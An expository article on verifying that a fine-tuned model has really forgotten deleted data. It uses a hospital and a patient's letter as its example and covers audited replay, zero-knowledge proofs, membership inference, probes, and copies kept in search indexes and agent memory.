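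The hospital could also cheat without falsifying the log. It could retrain on the other 9,999 letters but choose batches that push the model back towards its old weights, and every step would match the log. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes preventing this by having a publicly verifiable random number generator choose the batches. With 1,024 records and batches of ten, a trainer who chooses freely has about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible batches. Under the proposed scheme, the generator fixes the 103 batches used in each pass through the data.

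Random batches don't help if the remaining data contain a near-copy of the deleted record. Wang and colleagues propose flagging any record whose gradient is very close to the deleted one's, but they leave open what to do with flagged records, since a copy may belong to somebody else who wants it used. The hospital's near-copy might be a follow-up letter about the same patient. The patient's legal right would cover that letter too, so the flag would be useful even if nobody had tried to cheat.

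### What an auditor can learn by repeating the training

An auditor who reads the hospital's code can find mistakes, such as a deletion script that skips follow-up letters. But the code doesn't show that the hospital ever ran it, so the auditor also needs to repeat some or all of the training.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a language model. The company records each step, then seals the records by handing over a hash, a short digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered them. The auditor chooses steps at random only after receiving the hash, and recomputes them from the nearest saved checkpoint. Xia, Xu and Wang reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, so the dispute over tolerances need not arise for a model the size of the hospital's.

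Random checks can easily miss a single letter. If $k$ of $N$ steps are false and the auditor selects $s$ of them, the chance of selecting at least one false step is

$$1 - \binom{N-k}{s} \Big/ \binom{N}{s}.$$

An auditor who checks ten of 200 steps has a 5 per cent chance of catching a single false step and a 41 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten. If the hospital had secretly used the patient's letter in three steps, the chance would be 14 per cent. The actual chances are somewhat higher because the auditor also recomputes the steps between the checkpoint and the selected one. But the hospital's fine-tuning takes so little computation that an auditor could repeat all of it.

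Xia and colleagues stress that sealing the records doesn't make them true. Repeating the training in full would establish that the listed letters produce these weights. The auditor would still have to read or search the list to make sure no other letter discloses the diagnosis, and then check that the model in the doctors' system has the same hash as the audited one.

Keeping evidence can also undermine the erasure. The log of the original training run contains the patient's letter, along with saved weights that may reveal the diagnosis, so the hospital should keep only the log of the new run. Certified methods that add random noise have a similar problem. To repeat them exactly, an auditor needs the seed, the number from which the computer generated the noise. Anyone who has the seed can subtract noise added at the end and recover the weights it was meant to mask. The hospital and the auditor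 would both have to destroy the seed after the audit.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

The patient cannot repeat the training, because that would mean seeing 9,999 other people's letters. Instead, the hospital can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that it performed a computation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the first such system for unlearning produces three proofs: that the original training was genuine, that the unlearning took place, and that the record is no longer in the dataset.

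Newer systems differ in what they prove. Wang and colleagues' proof covers retraining without the deleted records. *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) deals with a company whose customers have adapted its model on their own phones. When the company asks for some of its training data to be unlearned, each phone sets a specified group of weights to zero, adjusts others to limit the damage, and proves that it did so. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the model's owner commits to a set of weights, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the owner proves what loss the model has on them. This proof does not cover how the model was trained.

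| System | What the proof covers | Largest model with reported proof times | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Retraining without the listed records | Network with 4 inputs, 4 hidden units and 4 outputs | 0.94 seconds per training step |
| Maheri and colleagues | A prescribed change to the weights | ViT-B/16, an image classifier | About 2 hours |
| Liang and colleagues | The loss on an auditor's texts | Language model with 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations |

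The system that proves retraining has the smallest model by far. Maheri and colleagues estimate that proving full retraining of their image classifier would take 25 million hours, or about 2,900 years, on their machine. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier. If the hospital's fine-tuning took 200 steps, proving it would take 50 hours even at that rate, and a language model is much larger. The most promising route for the hospital is to fine-tune only an adapter. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this the natural starting point for proofs of training, because the large base model stays fixed.

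Liang and colleagues' proof is already fast for large models, but it certifies the result of a behavioural test. It would stop the hospital from misreporting the model's loss on the patient's letter or testing a different model. The proof applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights. This copy might behave differently from the model in use, since rounding has restored supposedly forgotten text in other experiments.

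### A correct record of an inadequate procedure

A proof that the hospital ran a procedure establishes erasure only if the procedure erases. Retraining from a model that never saw the letter clearly does. For anything short of retraining, the hospital also needs a theorem showing that the procedure erases. An auditor could replay every step of RMU and find no fault in the log, yet training on ten texts might still restore most of the knowledge.

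In Maheri and colleagues' system, a proof shows that the phone zeroed the right weights, but no theorem shows that zeroing them removes the data's influence. The evidence for that comes from tests, including one that measures how well the deleted images can be told apart from similar images the model never saw. This test scored 50.2 per cent after unlearning, where 50 per cent is guessing. But it had scored only 54.0 per cent before unlearning, when the images' influence was certainly still there, so the near-chance score afterwards is very weak evidence of erasure.

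A proof could be combined with a certificate. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes proofs of differentially private training, which show that the trainer limited the size of the gradients and added the declared noise at each step. The noisy fine-tuning of Koloskova and colleagues uses the same two operations, so a similar proof could in principle show that the hospital had carried it out, without disclosing the noise. The noise would have to come from a source the hospital could not manipulate. Liang and colleagues also report that such a proof can take about 100 hours, even for a standard collection of small photographs.

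### Guessing whether a record was in the training data

Maheri and colleagues' test is a form of membership inference. In its simplest version, an attacker measures the model's loss on a record and guesses that the model was trained on it if the loss is low. But a letter made of standard phrases has a low loss in any medical model, so the attacker needs to know what its loss would be in a model not trained on it.

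Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that membership inference cannot prove that a model was trained on somebody's data. A convincing accusation needs a known rate of false alarms. To measure that rate, the accuser would need models trained the same way without the data, and an outsider cannot produce these for a large commercial model. Zhang and colleagues accepted two better kinds of evidence. One is extracting the data from the model. The other relies on a random string that the owner planted in the data beforehand. If the owner picked the string from a million equally likely candidates and the model assigns it the lowest loss, the chance of a coincidence is one in a million. Patients can't use this method because their doctors write the letters, so the patients have no chance to plant a string.

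The hospital can test for erasure better than an outsider because it can fine-tune dozens of models with the letter and dozens without it, then compare the unlearned model's loss on the letter with the losses in each group. A loss typical of the models trained with the letter would be good evidence that the unlearning had failed, but a loss typical of those trained without it would be weaker evidence of success, because the model might still disclose the diagnosis in other words.

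A weak version of the test can make a bad unlearning method look safe. In 2024 Jamie Hayes and colleagues compared attacks that apply one rule to every record with attacks tailored to each record. The tailored attacks were much stronger, so the usual tests had overstated how well unlearning protected people. Some unlearning methods also increased the risk for other records.

Averages can hide exposed patients here too. An attack that identifies 1 per cent of the deleted patients with certainty and guesses about the rest is right 50.5 per cent of the time, which looks like chance.

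### Looking for traces inside the model

With access to the weights, an examiner can also use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact from the model's activations. Suppose the hospital has removed the letters of 500 patients from the model. The examiner feeds the model the patients' names, trains a probe to predict who has diabetes from the activations for 250 of them, and tests it on the other 250. Some names suggest a person's age or sex, so the probe might beat chance even on a model that never saw the letters. If it does clearly better on the unlearned model than on one retrained without those letters, the unlearned model still holds information from them.

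A probe can detect a trace that the model never uses in its answers. Such a trace matters in law only if somebody is reasonably likely to read it, but a hospital technician with the weights and other patients' records could train the same probe. When the aim is to erase a capability, a hidden trace suggests, but does not prove, that a little training might restore the capability.

If one probe finds nothing, another might still find the fact, because the model could store it in a form that a simple classifier cannot read. A probe also has to be trained on many similar facts. A single patient's rare diagnosis doesn't provide enough examples, so the hospital would learn little about whether the model still holds the data that the patient asked it to erase.

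Xue and colleagues group verification methods by whether they use a model's responses or its internal parameters, and report that a model can pass one check and fail another. They warn that a company could publish only the favourable results. A regulator could reduce this risk by having the company name its tests before running them.

### Copies outside the weights

Even perfect evidence about the weights would not cover the rest of the system. The hospital may have connected the model to a search index so it can look up old letters when a doctor asks a question. A cache may hold recent answers for quick reuse. If the model works as an agent, carrying out tasks over several days, it may keep notes about patients in a separate memory. Xu and colleagues call it "split forgetting" when one part of a system has lost the information but another can still disclose it.

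Summaries are easy to overlook. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted secret strings in 50 conversation histories, which an agent's memory stored both in full and as summaries. The researchers deleted the full text and then tried to extract the strings. On a scale where zero means nothing was extracted, the worse of the two memory layers scored 0.20 with one language model and 0.22 with another. Rewriting the summaries after the deletion cut these scores to 0.11 and 0.10. Only deleting or blanking out everything derived from the strings brought the scores to zero.

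Another experiment removed medical questions from both a model and its memory of 2,000 entries. A search of the memory then returned none of the deleted entries, but the model still answered 73 per cent of the questions correctly, possibly by using general medical knowledge. Searching the memory could not show what the weights contained.

Xu and colleagues propose a strict rule for judging such systems. The examiner first lists every way the information could come out, the kinds of access to test and when to repeat the tests. A claim of removal passes only if the system passes every test on the list and still does its other work. If any test is missing, the claim is unsupported. Nobody may drop a difficult component from the list afterwards.

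They also suggest publishing the share of listed routes that were tested and the share that passed. If the hospital listed ten routes, tested eight and passed seven, the figures would be 80 and 70 per cent. The hospital could raise them to 86 and 79 per cent without changing its system by dividing one successful route into five. The rule also depends on a complete list, and a pass covers only the routes and times examined, so an old back-up could still restore the letter the following week.

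### What the hospital has to show

The rule about missing tests is consistent with the controller's duty to demonstrate compliance, under which the hospital's failure to check a search index counts against it. The law is less strict about coverage and does not require a test of every conceivable route.

Verification does not require cryptography either. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data-protection authority can demand access to the personal data it needs and to the equipment that processes them. Its inspectors could therefore read the 9,999 letters, repeat the fine-tuning and compare the weights, which would cost far less than a zero-knowledge proof. The patient has no such powers and would have to trust the authority's findings. A company that trained a model on much of the internet could not offer the authority such a simple check, because repeating the training would cost too much.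 If it used a heuristic unlearning method, it could supply the documentation that the EDPB expects, including complete logs, and still have no proof that the method had erased anything.
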